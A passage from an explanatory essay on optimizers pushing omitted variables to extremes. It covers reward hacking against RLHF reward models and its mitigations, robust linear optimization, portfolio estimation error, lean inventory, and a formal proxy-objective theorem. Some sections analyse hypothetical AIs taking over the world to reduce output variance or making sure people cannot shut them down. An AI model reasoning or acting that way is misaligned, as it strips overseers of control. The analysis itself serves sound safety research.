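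Whether responses that exploit the reward look far from the data depends on the representation used to measure distance. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to discard information that didn't help predict people's preferences. Responses that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the reward were clear outliers in these models' internal representation, but not in that of an ordinary reward model. An examiner who measures distance in the wrong representation could therefore miss the exploitation.

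### Keeping the optimizer out of untested regions

One remedy is to cap the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the score of a reference response and passes the result through a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and levels off at both ends. The sigmoid always rises, so it doesn't change which response scores highest. In the office, full power would still be best, but the sigmoid would change how much the controller gains by using it, which matters once something else holds the controller back.

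Suppose the controller's objective also includes a penalty of 0.001y² for using the fan. The controller then sets the fan to 50 with the original score and to about 10 with the sigmoid of r − 1. Most of this difference arises because the sigmoid makes the whole slope gentler, but its leveling off matters more when the leftover slope is steeper. If that slope is 1 instead of 0.1, the controller sets the fan to 100 with the original score and to about 5 with the sigmoid.

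In the main experiment by Fu and colleagues, a small language model that maximized the raw reward had a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1% against its starting point. With the sigmoid, the rate was 71%. Clipping each reward to within one standard deviation of the running average didn't help, presumably because the average, and therefore the ceiling, rises as the model exploits the reward. A fixed ceiling did help. The sigmoid made less difference with GRPO, the training algorithm mentioned earlier.

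*Ensembles* address the leftover slope more directly. Suppose five networks learn the comfort ratings from different random starting weights, and the controller uses the lowest of their five scores. This combined score rises in a given direction only if all five scores rise in that direction, which has a one-in-32 chance if the signs of their slopes are independent. The chance that the combined score falls on both sides of y = 0 is about 94%, compared with 25% for one network.

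This protection weakens as the number of untested inputs grows. With 100 of them, there is about a 99.8% chance that all five networks rise together in at least one of the 200 directions, and a thorough optimizer will search for such directions. Networks trained on the same data also tend to share errors. Bukharin and colleagues report that ensembles in earlier work slowed the exploitation of reward models but didn't prevent it. In their own tests, disagreement between two reward models was almost uncorrelated with quality for ordinary responses (−0.05) but strongly correlated with lower quality for responses chosen to provoke disagreement (−0.70).

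Taking the lowest score is a form of *pessimism*, which means lowering the reward where it is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives these reductions by having the reward model output a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure uncertainty with a second network trained to predict the reward model's internal values on ordinary responses. It predicts them badly on unusual responses, so they subtract its error from the reward model's score to penalize those responses. They tested this by having a language model write up to 512 answers to each problem and choosing the one with the highest adjusted score.

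| Method of choosing | School mathematics: best accuracy, then accuracy with 512 answers | Harder reasoning: best accuracy, then accuracy with 512 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model minus error | 82.6%, 81.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Smallest error only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Selecting answers with the reward model gave worse results when there were more answers to choose from, and the penalty prevented most of the decline in mathematics. But on the harder problems, choosing the most typical answer without the reward model worked best. The second network had trained only on the school mathematics, so this reward model was apparently a worse guide to unfamiliar problems than typicality.

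A pessimistic reward model can work even when the optimizer moves far from its data. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, adjusted a reward model to be pessimistic and then let a language model maximize it with no other restraint. The language model moved far from the original distribution of summaries but still wrote good ones. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), however, reports that keeping a model closer to its reference during a first round of training on fixed data made it exploit the reward more when training continued on its own responses.

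The other approach is to collect data where the optimizer goes. An examiner can move each input from the data toward the optimizer's choice and watch the learned score. If the score is still rising where the ratings stop, people can rate points beyond that. Bukharin and colleagues did something similar without new ratings. They took about 1,000 of the responses that their reward model had overrated, marked them as worse than ordinary ones, and added them to its training data. After two rounds, their search no longer found such responses, and language models could train against the reward model for three times as many steps before they began to exploit it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of optimizing and retraining and found that exploitation declined with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three.

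## Allowing for uncertain data

Even when people write an objective by hand, they have to estimate many of the numbers in it and in the constraints. Vertex solutions are sensitive to errors in those numbers because they leave no slack in the binding constraints. If the error in a binding constraint is equally likely to go either way, the solution violates that constraint half the time. With ten binding constraints and independent errors, the chance of satisfying all ten is about one in a thousand.

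### Small errors and large violations

Many violations are harmless. If each bowl takes 1% more clay than the potter expected, the last bowl comes out slightly small. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 linear problems from NETLIB to find out how often the damage is worse. NETLIB is a collection for testing solvers, and it includes real industrial problems.

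In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) solved each problem with the commercial program CPLEX, changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%, and checked whether the solution still satisfied the constraints. They treated numbers like 8.598819 as uncertain because they probably came from measurements. They treated simple fractions and every coefficient in an equality as exact.

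In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution then violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its limit. *Robust Optimization*, by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, reports that the violation exceeded 100% in six of the 13 and reached 210,000% in a problem called PILOT4.

One constraint in PILOT4 shows how a small error can cause a large violation. At the solver's solution, the constraint subtracts about 104,935 from about 104,958 and requires a remainder of at least 23.4. A 0.1% error in the amount subtracted is about 105, or 4.5 times the required remainder. Errors in separate coefficients would partly cancel, but when Ben-Tal and colleagues simulated random errors of up to 0.1%, the shortfall still exceeded 150% of the required remainder in 18% of the simulations.

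Avoiding these failures barely worsened the objective value. For every NETLIB problem, a solution that could withstand errors of 0.1% had an objective value within 1% of the original. The solver had therefore returned a plan with no slack that was less than 1% better than a plan with some.

### Portfolios that magnify errors

An optimizer can also go wrong by favoring options whose values are overestimated. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed choosing investments by maximizing expected return subject to a limit on variance. Without that limit the problem is linear, and the solution is to put everything in the asset with the highest expected return, as Cornuéjols, Elçi and Köppe (2022) note in *Portfolio optimization in the presence of estimation errors*. The limit spreads the money across assets, but the optimizer still favors those with the highest estimated returns.

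Michaud (1989) complained in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that this method tends to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs. Without further constraints, it can do worse than dividing the money equally.

Suppose ten assets all have a true expected return of 5%, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 8.1%, so an investor who picks that asset will expect about 8.1% but earn 5% on average. With 100 such assets, the highest estimate will average about 10%, so the gap grows with the number of assets to choose from. Broadie found a similar pattern in the simulations in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*, where the errors grew with the number of securities.

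Cornuéjols and colleagues ran 10,000 trials using the statistics of real assets. When the optimizer had only one observation of each asset's return, its portfolios earned less on average than an equal split. With 24 observations, they did much better.

In 2006 Mark Kritzman called Michaud's complaint hype, based on two example portfolios, and Michaud (2019) replied in *Comment on*. A book chapter, *Error Maximization*, calls it a fallacy that optimized portfolios are hypersensitive to errors, though it accepts that optimizers put too much into assets whose returns people have overestimated.

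Part of the disagreement may be about which outcome has to be sensitive to errors in the data. If two companies' shares are almost identical as investments, a tiny error can move all the money from one to the other while costing the investor almost nothing. But if a town depends on one of the companies for jobs, and the objective omits those jobs, the move could matter a great deal to the town.

### The robust counterpart of one constraint

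*Robust optimization* deals with errors by requiring a solution to satisfy the constraints for every value that the uncertain numbers might take. These values are called the *uncertainty set*, and the problem with this stricter requirement is called the *robust counterpart* of the original. Ben-Tal and colleagues trace the approach to A. L. Soyster's work in 1973 and report that it attracted little research until about 1997.

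We can derive the counterpart one constraint at a time. Suppose the constraint is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … ≤ b, and each true coefficient aⱼ is an estimate āⱼ plus an error eⱼ. The constraint holds for every possible error if it holds for the worst one, so the counterpart is

ā₁x₁ + ā₂x₂ + … + (the largest possible e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + …) ≤ b

The part in parentheses is a safety margin, and it depends on the shape of the uncertainty set.

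In a *box*, each error can be anything from −δⱼ to δⱼ, whatever the others are. The worst case puts every error at its limit, in whichever direction does the most harm, so the margin is

δ₁|x₁| + δ₂|x₂| + …

If the variables can't be negative, this just adds δⱼ to each coefficient. The problem stays linear with the same number of constraints, so at least one optimal solution is still at a vertex, and most of its variables can still be zero.

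Ben-Tal and colleagues give an example in which allowing for errors moves the solution from one corner to another. A company makes a drug from an active ingredient, which it can extract from either of two raw materials. The second material costs slightly less per gram of the ingredient, so in the ordinary solution the company buys only that one and makes $8,820 if the data are exact. But the amount of the ingredient in the second material can vary by 2%, compared with 0.5% in the first. If the second turns out 2% weaker, the company makes less of the drug and loses more than a fifth of its profit. In the robust solution, which guarantees a profit of $8,295, the company buys only the first material, so the amount of one material is still zero.

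It is unlikely that every error will be at its worst at once. An *ellipsoid* excludes such combinations by limiting the errors jointly:

(e₁/δ₁)² + (e₂/δ₂)² + … ≤ Ω²

Here Ω sets the size of the ellipsoid. To find the margin, we can write each eⱼxⱼ as (eⱼ/δⱼ) × (δⱼxⱼ). The sum is then the dot product of two vectors, which is largest when they point the same way and equals the product of their lengths. The first vector's length is at most Ω, so the margin is

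Ω√(δ₁²x₁² + δ₂²x₂² + …)

If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviations δⱼ, choosing Ω = 5.24 keeps the chance of violating the constraint below one in a million. The margin is curved, so the problem is no longer linear, but Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* that it can still be solved efficiently.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim later proposed a set with an adjustable *budget*, Γ, which limits how many coefficients can be wrong by their full δⱼ. If Γ is a whole number, the margin is the sum of the Γ largest values of δⱼ|xⱼ|. A budget of zero gives the original problem, and a budget equal to the number of coefficients gives the box. For budgets in between, the margin is smaller than the box's, and the problem can still be written as a linear one.

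Ben-Tal and Nemirovski compared the box and the ellipsoid by designing an antenna with 40 rings. The designer chooses how much to amplify each ring's signal. The antenna should have a response of about 1 to signals from almost directly overhead and as little response as possible to signals from lower angles. If the amplification is exact, the ordinary linear solution limits the unwanted response to 0.018. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the unwanted response was at least 97 in each of 100 simulated antennas. The box design kept it to about 0.11 and the ellipsoidal design to about 0.065, with or without those errors.

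### Two assets and the shape of the uncertainty

Suppose an investor puts a share w of a dollar in one asset and the rest in another. The first is estimated to return $1.10 per dollar and the second $1.09. If the investor trusts these estimates, the return is 1.10w + 1.09(1 − w), which is highest at w = 1.

Now suppose each estimate could be wrong by $0.05, and the investor wants the highest guaranteed return. With a box, the worst case is that both assets return $0.05 less than expected. The first then returns $1.05 and the second $1.04, so the investor still puts everything in the first.

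With an ellipsoid, here a circle of radius 0.05, both errors can't be at their worst together. The guaranteed return is

1.09 + 0.01w − 0.05√(w² + (1 − w)²)

Moving money to the first asset adds 0.01 per unit of w, but it also makes the portfolio less balanced, which increases the last term. The two effects cancel when

0.01 = 0.05(2w − 1)/√(w² + (1 − w)²)

The solution is w = 4/7, so about 57% of the money goes to the first asset and 43% to the second.

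| Uncertainty set | Share in the first asset | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $1.10 |
| Box, up to 0.05 each | 100% | $1.05 |
| Circle, radius 0.05 | 57% | $1.06 |
| Budget of one full error | 50% | $1.07 |

The guarantees aren't directly comparable, because each covers a different set of errors. Under the budget, the split is exactly half because the larger holding determines the margin, and an even split makes that holding as small as possible. If Γ can take fractional values, the solution jumps. With these numbers, everything goes to the first asset if Γ is below 0.2 or above 1.8, and half goes to each asset in between.

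So the same estimates, each uncertain by at most 0.05, can leave the corner solution in place or replace it with an almost even split. Even with a curved set, the investor puts everything in the first asset if the gap between the estimated returns is at least as large as the circle's radius. This would happen if the first asset's estimate rose to $1.14, or if better data reduced the radius to 0.01.

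Cornuéjols and colleagues point out that an ellipsoid changes nothing when the uncertainty in expected returns has the same shape as the portfolio's ordinary risk, as some analysts assume, and the limit on risk binds. Every portfolio at that limit then has the same margin, so the optimizer chooses the same one as before. In their simulations, a sphere did better than the ordinary method, but only when they chose its size well.

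They also prove that hedging has a drawback when a corner is the right answer. If the first asset is truly better but the estimates favor the second, no ellipsoid with independent errors leads the investor to put everything in the first. Some ellipsoids bring the investor as close to that as you like, but finding one requires information about the true returns.

### Whether an uncertain agent would avoid extremes

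*AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that omitted variables are likely to go to extremes only if the optimizer knows its environment perfectly, which no real agent does. The writer imagines an AI that maximizes paperclip production and could use the whole solar system to do it. Undiscovered physics might make this a bad plan, or a hostile civilization might notice the AI's power use and destroy it. The writer expects many intelligent agents to gather knowledge first, avoid irreversible steps, and make paperclips only with resources they can safely spare.

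Uncertainty alone doesn't have this effect. The investor facing a box of errors was uncertain and still chose a corner, and the drug company moved to a new one. An agent that maximizes the average result may not hedge at all. If the errors in the two returns average zero, the average return is still 1.10w + 1.09(1 − w), and the agent puts everything in the first asset however large the errors are. Caution helps when a bad surprise does more harm than a good one does good, or when the agent can't undo its mistake.

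The writer's better argument is about mistakes that can't be undone. Textbook optimization lets the optimizer pick any state regardless of what came before, but in the real world some states rule out others. If a black hole swallowed the Earth, nobody could bring it back. An agent that is still learning therefore has a reason to keep its options open.

How much allowing for uncertain data protects an omitted variable depends on what the agent is unsure of. Suppose the dam operator, who has ten units of water and wants as much as possible for the fields, suspects that a dry river would let the canal fill with silt. The fields would then lose six units, but leaving two units in the river would prevent this. If the chance of silting is ½, drying the river gives the fields seven units on average and leaving two units gives them eight, so the operator leaves two.

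The river gets two units because that is what the canal needs, even if the fish need five. If the operator learns that silt isn't a problem, the river goes dry. A reliable test would raise the fields' average supply from eight units to nine, so it would be worth up to one unit of water. The simplest test is to dry out the river for a while and see what happens.

A reply to the post made a similar point about the paperclip AI. It could use a decent share of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope than people have made and look for dangers in distant parts of the universe. It would also have reason to prepare for whatever it found and make sure people couldn't shut it down. Another commenter objected that the post hadn't considered whether the value of information would itself lead to extremes, or shown why caution would be the best policy.

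Other replies questioned how much caution the unknown could justify. One can defend any action by imagining a powerful observer who will punish everything else, so the argument needs some limit. A commenter suggested that an AI could take control of the Earth without killing anyone and then have plenty of time to decide whether killing people would be a mistake. Another thought that cautious AIs would eventually lose to a reckless one. The post's argument might show only that someone could build a very cautious agent, not that such agents are likely or that they wouldn't fail a little later.

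The writer conceded from the start that an AI might store human DNA and then treat the elimination of humanity as reversible, so its caution probably wouldn't improve people's chances of survival. The writer also thought the idea would be hard to test. An experimenter can train an agent to be careful by punishing rashness, but the writer predicted that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out the need for caution without that training.

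The post is right that uncertainty can restrain an optimizer, but the restraint protects what the objective depends on. It protects an omitted variable only if that variable might turn out to be useful to the objective, and only as much as that use requires.

### Removing the uncertainty

The argument about the AI that has to make 15 widgets also starts from an uncertain world, but it concludes that the AI has a reason to bring the world under control rather than hold back.

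The optimizer's expected score is −Var(v) − (m − 15)², where v is the number of widgets and m is the average of v. This follows from squaring v − 15 = (v − m) + (m − 15), because the cross term averages to zero. With m at 15, only a lower variance can raise the score. The best possible variance is zero, far below what any ordinary factory achieves. Asking for a moderate number of widgets therefore creates a reason to push something else, the variance, to an unusual value. Any smooth score with a rounded peak at 15, not just a squared one, penalizes variation around 15.

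But the gains shrink quickly. If output has a standard deviation of two widgets, the expected score is −4. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 raises the expected score by 3, reducing it to 0.1 adds another 0.99, and removing the remaining variation adds only 0.01.

This justifies something as drastic as taking over the world only if the takeover removes more variation than it adds. Suppose the takeover would make output perfectly steady if it worked, but has a 1% chance of failing, after which the AI makes no widgets. A failure scores −225, so the expected score is −2.25. An AI whose output has a standard deviation of 1 would score −1 by carrying on as before, so it should attempt the takeover only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 225. If ordinary measures have already reduced the standard deviation to 0.1, the chance has to be below 1 in 22,500.

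A long horizon weakens this restraint. If the AI receives a score every year and would lose only one year's production in a failed takeover, the 1% risk reduces its expected total score by 2.25 points, once. Removing the last 0.01 points of variance adds 0.01 points every year, which makes up for that loss after about 225 years.

The argument also works only if drastic action is possible and carries almost no penalty. A penalty for effort or disruption would prevent such action if it exceeded the remaining gain, which is only 0.01 points a year when the standard deviation is 0.1. The designers could also accept any number of widgets from 10 to 20. If output is normally distributed with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance of missing that range is less than one in a million. An exact maximizer would still reduce that chance if doing so carried no penalty, but even a tiny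 penalty would outweigh the benefit.

An examiner can therefore estimate how much variation would remain after ordinary precautions, such as repairing machines early or holding spare stock, and compare the value of removing the rest with the cost and risk of doing so. If the optimizer's model omits that cost and risk, more control will score higher even when the gain is negligible.

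## Applying the checks to inventory in lean supply chains

Factories also hold spare stock as a precaution, and *lean production* means running them with as little of it as possible. After the COVID-19 pandemic, critics blamed lean production for empty shelves and idle assembly lines. Their complaint resembles Russell's claim, because they thought companies had minimized cost, left resilience out of the objective, and given up their safety margin as a result.

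Resilience here means how long a factory can keep running when deliveries stop. It is coupled to cost because the spare stock that provides it takes up space and ties up money. A company that minimizes cost therefore has a reason to cut stock, but it may not cut stock to zero, because running out of parts also costs money.

### What just-in-time production is for

The best-known part of lean production is *just-in-time* production, in which each stage of a factory makes only what the next stage needs, when it needs it. Toyota, which developed the method, says its purpose is to eliminate waste and deliver good cars quickly and cheaply. A car has more than 30,000 parts, and making them all after a customer placed an order would take months, so each stage keeps the minimum stock it needs to replace what the next stage takes. Toyota's target is therefore low but above zero. A teaching page from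 DePaul University gives a stricter ultimate goal of "zero or very close to zero inventory".

Cutting stock also helps find defects. If a machine breaks down while a week's supply of the parts it makes is on the shelf, nobody downstream notices. In the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Why reduce inventory further?*, the management writer Michael Ballé recalls a visitor from Toyota who drew a lake with rocks on the bottom. The water stood for inventory and the rocks for problems, which appear when the water level falls. Ballé calls this "problem finding" and recommends reducing inventory even when it is already low. He also admits that workers see inventory as the safety net that lets them deliver on time.

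*The Birth of Lean* (Shimokawa and Fujimoto, 2009) includes a talk by Michikazu Tanaka, a former Daihatsu manager, about learning the method from Taiichi Ohno of Toyota. On his first visit, in 1967, Ohno told Tanaka that nobody could improve anything with so many parts lying around. Tanaka later ran a line on which no process could start its next cycle until every process had finished the current one. People were always waiting for someone to catch up, and at first the line made only four or five vehicles an hour. Ohno told them to fix the cause of that morning's delay before the afternoon.

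Removing slack this way makes every problem expensive so that people will solve it. That works for problems inside the factory, but not for an earthquake, which a carmaker can't prevent. According to another column from the Lean Enterprise Institute, reducing inventories in general is "a sure way to fail" unless managers can see where each problem appears.

### The newsvendor model

In the standard model of how much to stock, a newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller bears an *excess cost* for each unsold paper and a *shortage cost* for each customer who leaves without a paper.

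Suppose the seller has q papers and considers buying one more. If demand is higher than q, the extra paper avoids a shortage cost, s. Otherwise it adds an excess cost, e. The seller should keep buying until the two effects balance:

s × P(demand is above q) = e × P(demand is at most q)

which means that

P(demand is at most q) = s/(s + e)

Suppose daily demand for newspapers is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the excess cost is 1, and the shortage cost is 9. The seller should stock enough newspapers to meet demand on 90% of days, which is about 126. Now suppose the seller's objective leaves out some or all of the shortage cost.

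| Shortage cost counted | Best stock | Days when stock meets demand | True average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 126 | 90% | 35 |
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 80 |
| 1/9 | 74 | 10% | 240 |
| 0 | 0 | Almost none | 900 |

Leaving out eight-ninths of the shortage cost lowers the stock by only a fifth but more than doubles the true cost. A seller who counts only about 1% of the shortage cost still buys 74 papers. Stock falls to zero only if the shortage cost the seller counts is less than about a three-millionth of the excess cost. Omitting most of the shortage cost therefore moves the optimal stock a long way, but not to a corner.

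Stock can fall even when nothing is missing from the objective. If better forecasts cut the standard deviation of demand from 20 to 10, a seller who counts the full shortage cost needs only 113 papers to meet demand on 90% of days. Lean production is supposed to reduce stock by making supply and demand more predictable. To distinguish this from neglect of shortage costs, an examiner should check how often the company runs out as well as how much stock it holds.

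### Why stock for rare disasters can fall to zero

The newsvendor expects to sell papers every day, so the first few are almost certain to be useful. But most of the time, nobody needs any of the stock that a company holds only for disasters.

Suppose a chip factory has a 2% chance each year of shutting down for 120 days. Holding an extra day's supply of chips costs a carmaker $10,000 a year, and each day of lost production costs it $400,000. On average, each extra day's supply saves 2% of $400,000, or $8,000 a year. That is less than the $10,000 holding cost, so the carmaker holds no extra chips.

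Now suppose each lost day also costs workers and suppliers $300,000, which the carmaker's objective omits. If we count everyone's losses, each day's supply saves $14,000 a year, and the best buffer is the full 120 days. This problem is linear, so the omission moves the solution from one end of the useful range to the other. If shutdowns varied in length, the best buffer could lie in between, because the last few days' supply would rarely be used. But the best buffer would still be zero if the first day's supply weren't worth holding.

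Companies can also end up holding no extra stock because they underestimate the risk. If the carmaker thinks the chance of a shutdown is 1% instead of 2%, it will hold no extra chips even if it counts everyone's losses.

### What companies hold

American companies reduced their stock, but it stayed well above zero. According to *What Actually Happened to the Inventories of American Companies*, the median manufacturer held 96 days' worth in 1981 and 81 days' worth in 2000. Stocks of half-finished goods, which just-in-time production targets most directly, fell by about 6% a year, while stocks of finished goods didn't fall. *US Retail and wholesale inventory performance from 1981 to 2004* (2007) reports that wholesalers' stocks fell from 73 days' worth to 49 over that period, but retailers' stocks didn't start to fall until about 1995.

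The trend reversed around 2004, when American inventories began to rise as manufacturers bought more from China (Horwich, 2022). Shipments take about 30 days and often arrive late, so companies kept more parts on hand. In a model by the economist Maria Jose Carreras Valle, the growth of Chinese supply explains 34% of the rise. The newsvendor model would predict such a rise, since a longer wait for the next delivery makes demand over that period less certain. Roumiantsev and Netessine (2012) studied 722 American companies from 1992 to 2002 and also found higher inventories where demand was less predictable and delivery times were longer.

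Investors' returns also suggest an interior optimum. In the study of manufacturers, companies with unusually high inventories had poor long-term stock returns, those with slightly below-average inventories did well, and those with the lowest had only ordinary returns. This is a correlation, and some companies may have had low inventories for reasons unrelated to lean production, but it gives no sign that less inventory is always better.

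*Spread Too Thin* (Ortiz, 2023) compares lean companies with better-stocked ones. Ortiz used news reports and company filings to identify about 185 American manufacturers that adopted just-in-time production. After adoption, their inventories fell by about 13% relative to sales, and their sales rose by 9%. Adopters also had steadier sales than other companies. Ortiz doesn't claim that just-in-time production caused all of this, since better-run companies may be more likely to adopt it.

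The drawback appeared when bad weather struck a supplier. In Ortiz's strictest comparison, between customers of the same supplier in the same year, adopters' sales fell 8.6% more than other companies' and their employment fell 6.6% more. In a looser comparison, the differences were 2.5% and 1.4%, too small to distinguish from chance. The weather records were for suppliers' headquarters, which may be far from their factories, so the true effect could be larger.

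Ortiz also built a model of the whole economy. In it, companies' profits in normal times are 8.8% higher with modern inventory practices than with those of the 1970s and 1980s, but a supply disruption on the scale of the pandemic reduces output by more than twice as much. The companies don't anticipate the disruption, so it is missing from their objective. They still hold some stock because each order has a fixed cost, so ordering less often saves money.

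### Toyota before and after the earthquake

On March 11, 2011, the Tōhoku earthquake and tsunami cut off many of Toyota's suppliers. Reuters' *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* reports that the company thought it might have trouble getting more than 1,200 parts and materials. Production took about four months to return to normal in Japan and six months elsewhere.

Toyota lacked information as well as stock. *How Toyota kept making cars when the chips were down* (Barrett, 2021) describes managers who wanted to send engineers to repair damaged plants but didn't know the names or addresses of their suppliers' suppliers. They phoned around and stuck what they learned on the walls. Toyota later built a database of these companies, which cut the time to locate a problem from two weeks to 12 hours.

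Toyota also began requiring suppliers to hold a two- to six-month supply of chips, depending on how long orders took to arrive. It paid for this by returning part of the annual price cuts it demanded from them. According to Supply Chain Dive, Toyota wanted more stock of the parts it considered most important. BloombergQuint's *How Toyota's Supply Chain Helped It Weather the Chip Shortage* reports that Toyota's inventory almost doubled in the decade after the earthquake.

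The rule proved useful when chips ran short in 2021. General Motors made 278,000 fewer vehicles through May, and Ford halved its production in the second quarter. Toyota kept production largely on target until May and expected to lose only 20,000 vehicles in Japan, less than 1% of its output there. From April to June it sold the most cars in North America, a position only General Motors had held since 1998.

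A Toyota spokesman told Reuters that the plan was "a classic lean solution", since keeping inventories low is meant to reveal the most dangerous bottlenecks. Alternatively, Toyota may have underestimated a cost until the earthquake revealed it, then added stock to account for it. On either account, the objective still favored low stock for most parts, with exceptions for those that were slow to replace.

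### Whether lean production caused the shortages

Early in the pandemic, when hospitals were short of drugs and equipment, a writer in Supply Chain Dive concluded that "we have become too lean". In January 2022, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported in *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* that the median buyer had less than five days' supply of the chips that were hardest to get. With so little inventory, an American plant could shut down if a chip factory overseas closed for two or three weeks.

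But in 2019 the median buyer had 40 days' supply of those chips. The drop to five days was mostly a result of the shortage, so it can't be the original cause. The Department of Commerce found that demand had risen by as much as 17% in two years, and that the main bottleneck was the capacity of chip factories, which had been over 90% utilized since the middle of 2020. Chipmakers often didn't know how much their customers would need, and customers didn't always know where their chips came from. In early 2021, a cold snap closed factories in Texas, and a fire in Japan damaged a plant owned by Renesas, one of Toyota's main chip suppliers.

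How much a buffer helps depends on which of these problems it has to cover. If supply had stayed at its 2019 level while demand rose by 17%, a buyer with 40 days' stock would have run out after about eight months, and one with six months' stock after almost three years. If deliveries had stopped completely, 40 days' stock would have lasted 40 days. Renesas took until the end of June to recover fully from a fire in March, so buyers that depended on the damaged plant could have run out even with 2019 stock levels.

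Larger buffers may also help the industry as a whole less than Toyota's success suggests. Reuters reports that Harman, which makes car audio systems and displays, was short of some chips by November 2020 but had to put Toyota first under its agreement. Some of Toyota's protection therefore left Harman's other customers worse off. If every carmaker had tried to build up six months' stock during the shortage, the shortage would have worsened. They would have needed to build up that stock earlier, while chip factories had spare capacity.

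Defenders of lean production add, in an article from the Lean Enterprise Institute, that just-in-time production stops at the factory, while most goods in rich countries come from the other side of the world through a long transport network. Carreras Valle, quoted by Horwich, thinks that companies had insured themselves against ordinary delays but not a pandemic, because insuring against the worst case would be "incredibly costly". That may have been reasonable for each company, but companies would usually leave the harm a shutdown does to their workers and customers out of the calculation.

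The evidence suggests that lean practice made companies more vulnerable to shortages that mostly began elsewhere. Extra stock would have helped with temporary closures, but only more chip factories could have met a lasting rise in demand.

### Whether companies now hold more

Recent American figures show stock falling relative to sales, which we wouldn't expect if the pandemic had persuaded companies to keep larger buffers for good. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing and Trade Inventories and Sales* (2026) puts total business inventories at 1.32 months of sales in March 2026, down from 1.38 a year earlier. The figure for September was 1.33, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Trade Sales Outpace Business Inventory Growth in September* (2026). The ratio fell further among wholesalers, from 1.34 to 1.21 in the year to September, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Wholesalers' Inventories Rose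 in September* (2026).

The dollar value of companies' inventories rose, but sales grew faster. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Advance Economic Indicators Report, August 2026* (2026) shows wholesale inventories up 6.6% from a year earlier and retail inventories up 4.8%, not adjusted for price changes. The Census Bureau revised its retail and wholesale data that autumn, so the spring and autumn figures aren't strictly comparable.

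These totals can't show whether companies are better prepared. A carmaker could double its stock of chips while cutting its stock of seats, and the total might fall even though it could survive a longer chip shortage.

### A corner or an interior optimum

Lean production leads to an interior optimum for everyday stock. Companies count at least some of the cost of running out, so they keep weeks of inventory and hold more when deliveries are slow or demand is uncertain. Leaving out losses to workers and customers makes the stock too low but doesn't reduce it to zero.

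Protection against rare disasters is more likely to end up at a true corner. Everyday stock provides some protection incidentally, but a company may find that no extra stock is worth holding for disasters. The same is true of backup suppliers. Bulk discounts favor a single supplier, and finding and testing a second one has a fixed cost, so a company that minimizes its costs in normal times will often buy a part from only one. Toyota's continuity plan calls for several suppliers of the same part, so that it can move orders if one fails. A company that leaves such failures out of its objective may have 40 days' stock of a part but no backup supplier.

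## Judging when an extreme value does harm

A carmaker with no backup supplier has pushed one variable to its limit, but that may be the best choice for everyone if a second supplier would cost more than the shutdowns it would prevent. Whether an extreme value does harm also depends on what we compare the outcome with, because an outcome can be worse than the best one available and still better than what people had before.

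Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model allows both comparisons. One theorem concerns where omitted variables end up, and another concerns how bad the result can be for people.

### A world with a single budget

In the model, the state of the world is a list of L *attributes*, which are all the things people care about. People want more of each, so true utility, U, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. A *cost function*, C, also rises with each attribute. A state is feasible if C is zero or less and no attribute is below its lower bound. If x and y can total at most ten units, for example, C is x + y − 10.

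The designers can't list everything that matters, so they give a machine a proxy objective that depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each of them. The machine starts from the current state and moves continuously through feasible states. Eventually the proxy approaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit if it has none. The model doesn't otherwise restrict the route.

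The waterwheel doesn't fit this model, because water left in the river helps supply the fields. Room temperature doesn't fit either, because people want it neither too high nor too low. We could replace it with closeness to 20°C, which people want more of and which takes fuel to achieve. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wrote that the results depend heavily on the assumptions of steady increase, and that someone reading quickly could think the paper shows more than it does.

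### Why omitted attributes fall to their lower bounds

Theorem 1 states that if the machine's path settles at some state s, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof shows that any other resting place could be improved:

1. Suppose an omitted attribute, k, is above its lower bound at s.
2. Lower k slightly. Cost rises with every attribute, so this frees part of the budget.
3. Spend what is freed on a named attribute, j. Because C is continuous, some small increase in j is affordable.
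4. The proxy ignores k and rises with j, so the new state has a higher proxy than s. But the machine's path ends at s, so no feasible state can have a higher proxy. The supposition in the first step must be false.

None of these steps uses true utility. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), which reexamines the model, the philosopher Sven Neth points out that the theorem therefore also covers a proxy that people don't value at all. Suppose a publisher cares only about the quality of its books, but pays writers by length because its longer books have tended to be better. Length and quality both take a writer's time. A writer who maximizes length will put no time into quality, and the correlation that made length look like a good proxy will disappear.

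### When the lower bound is the right place

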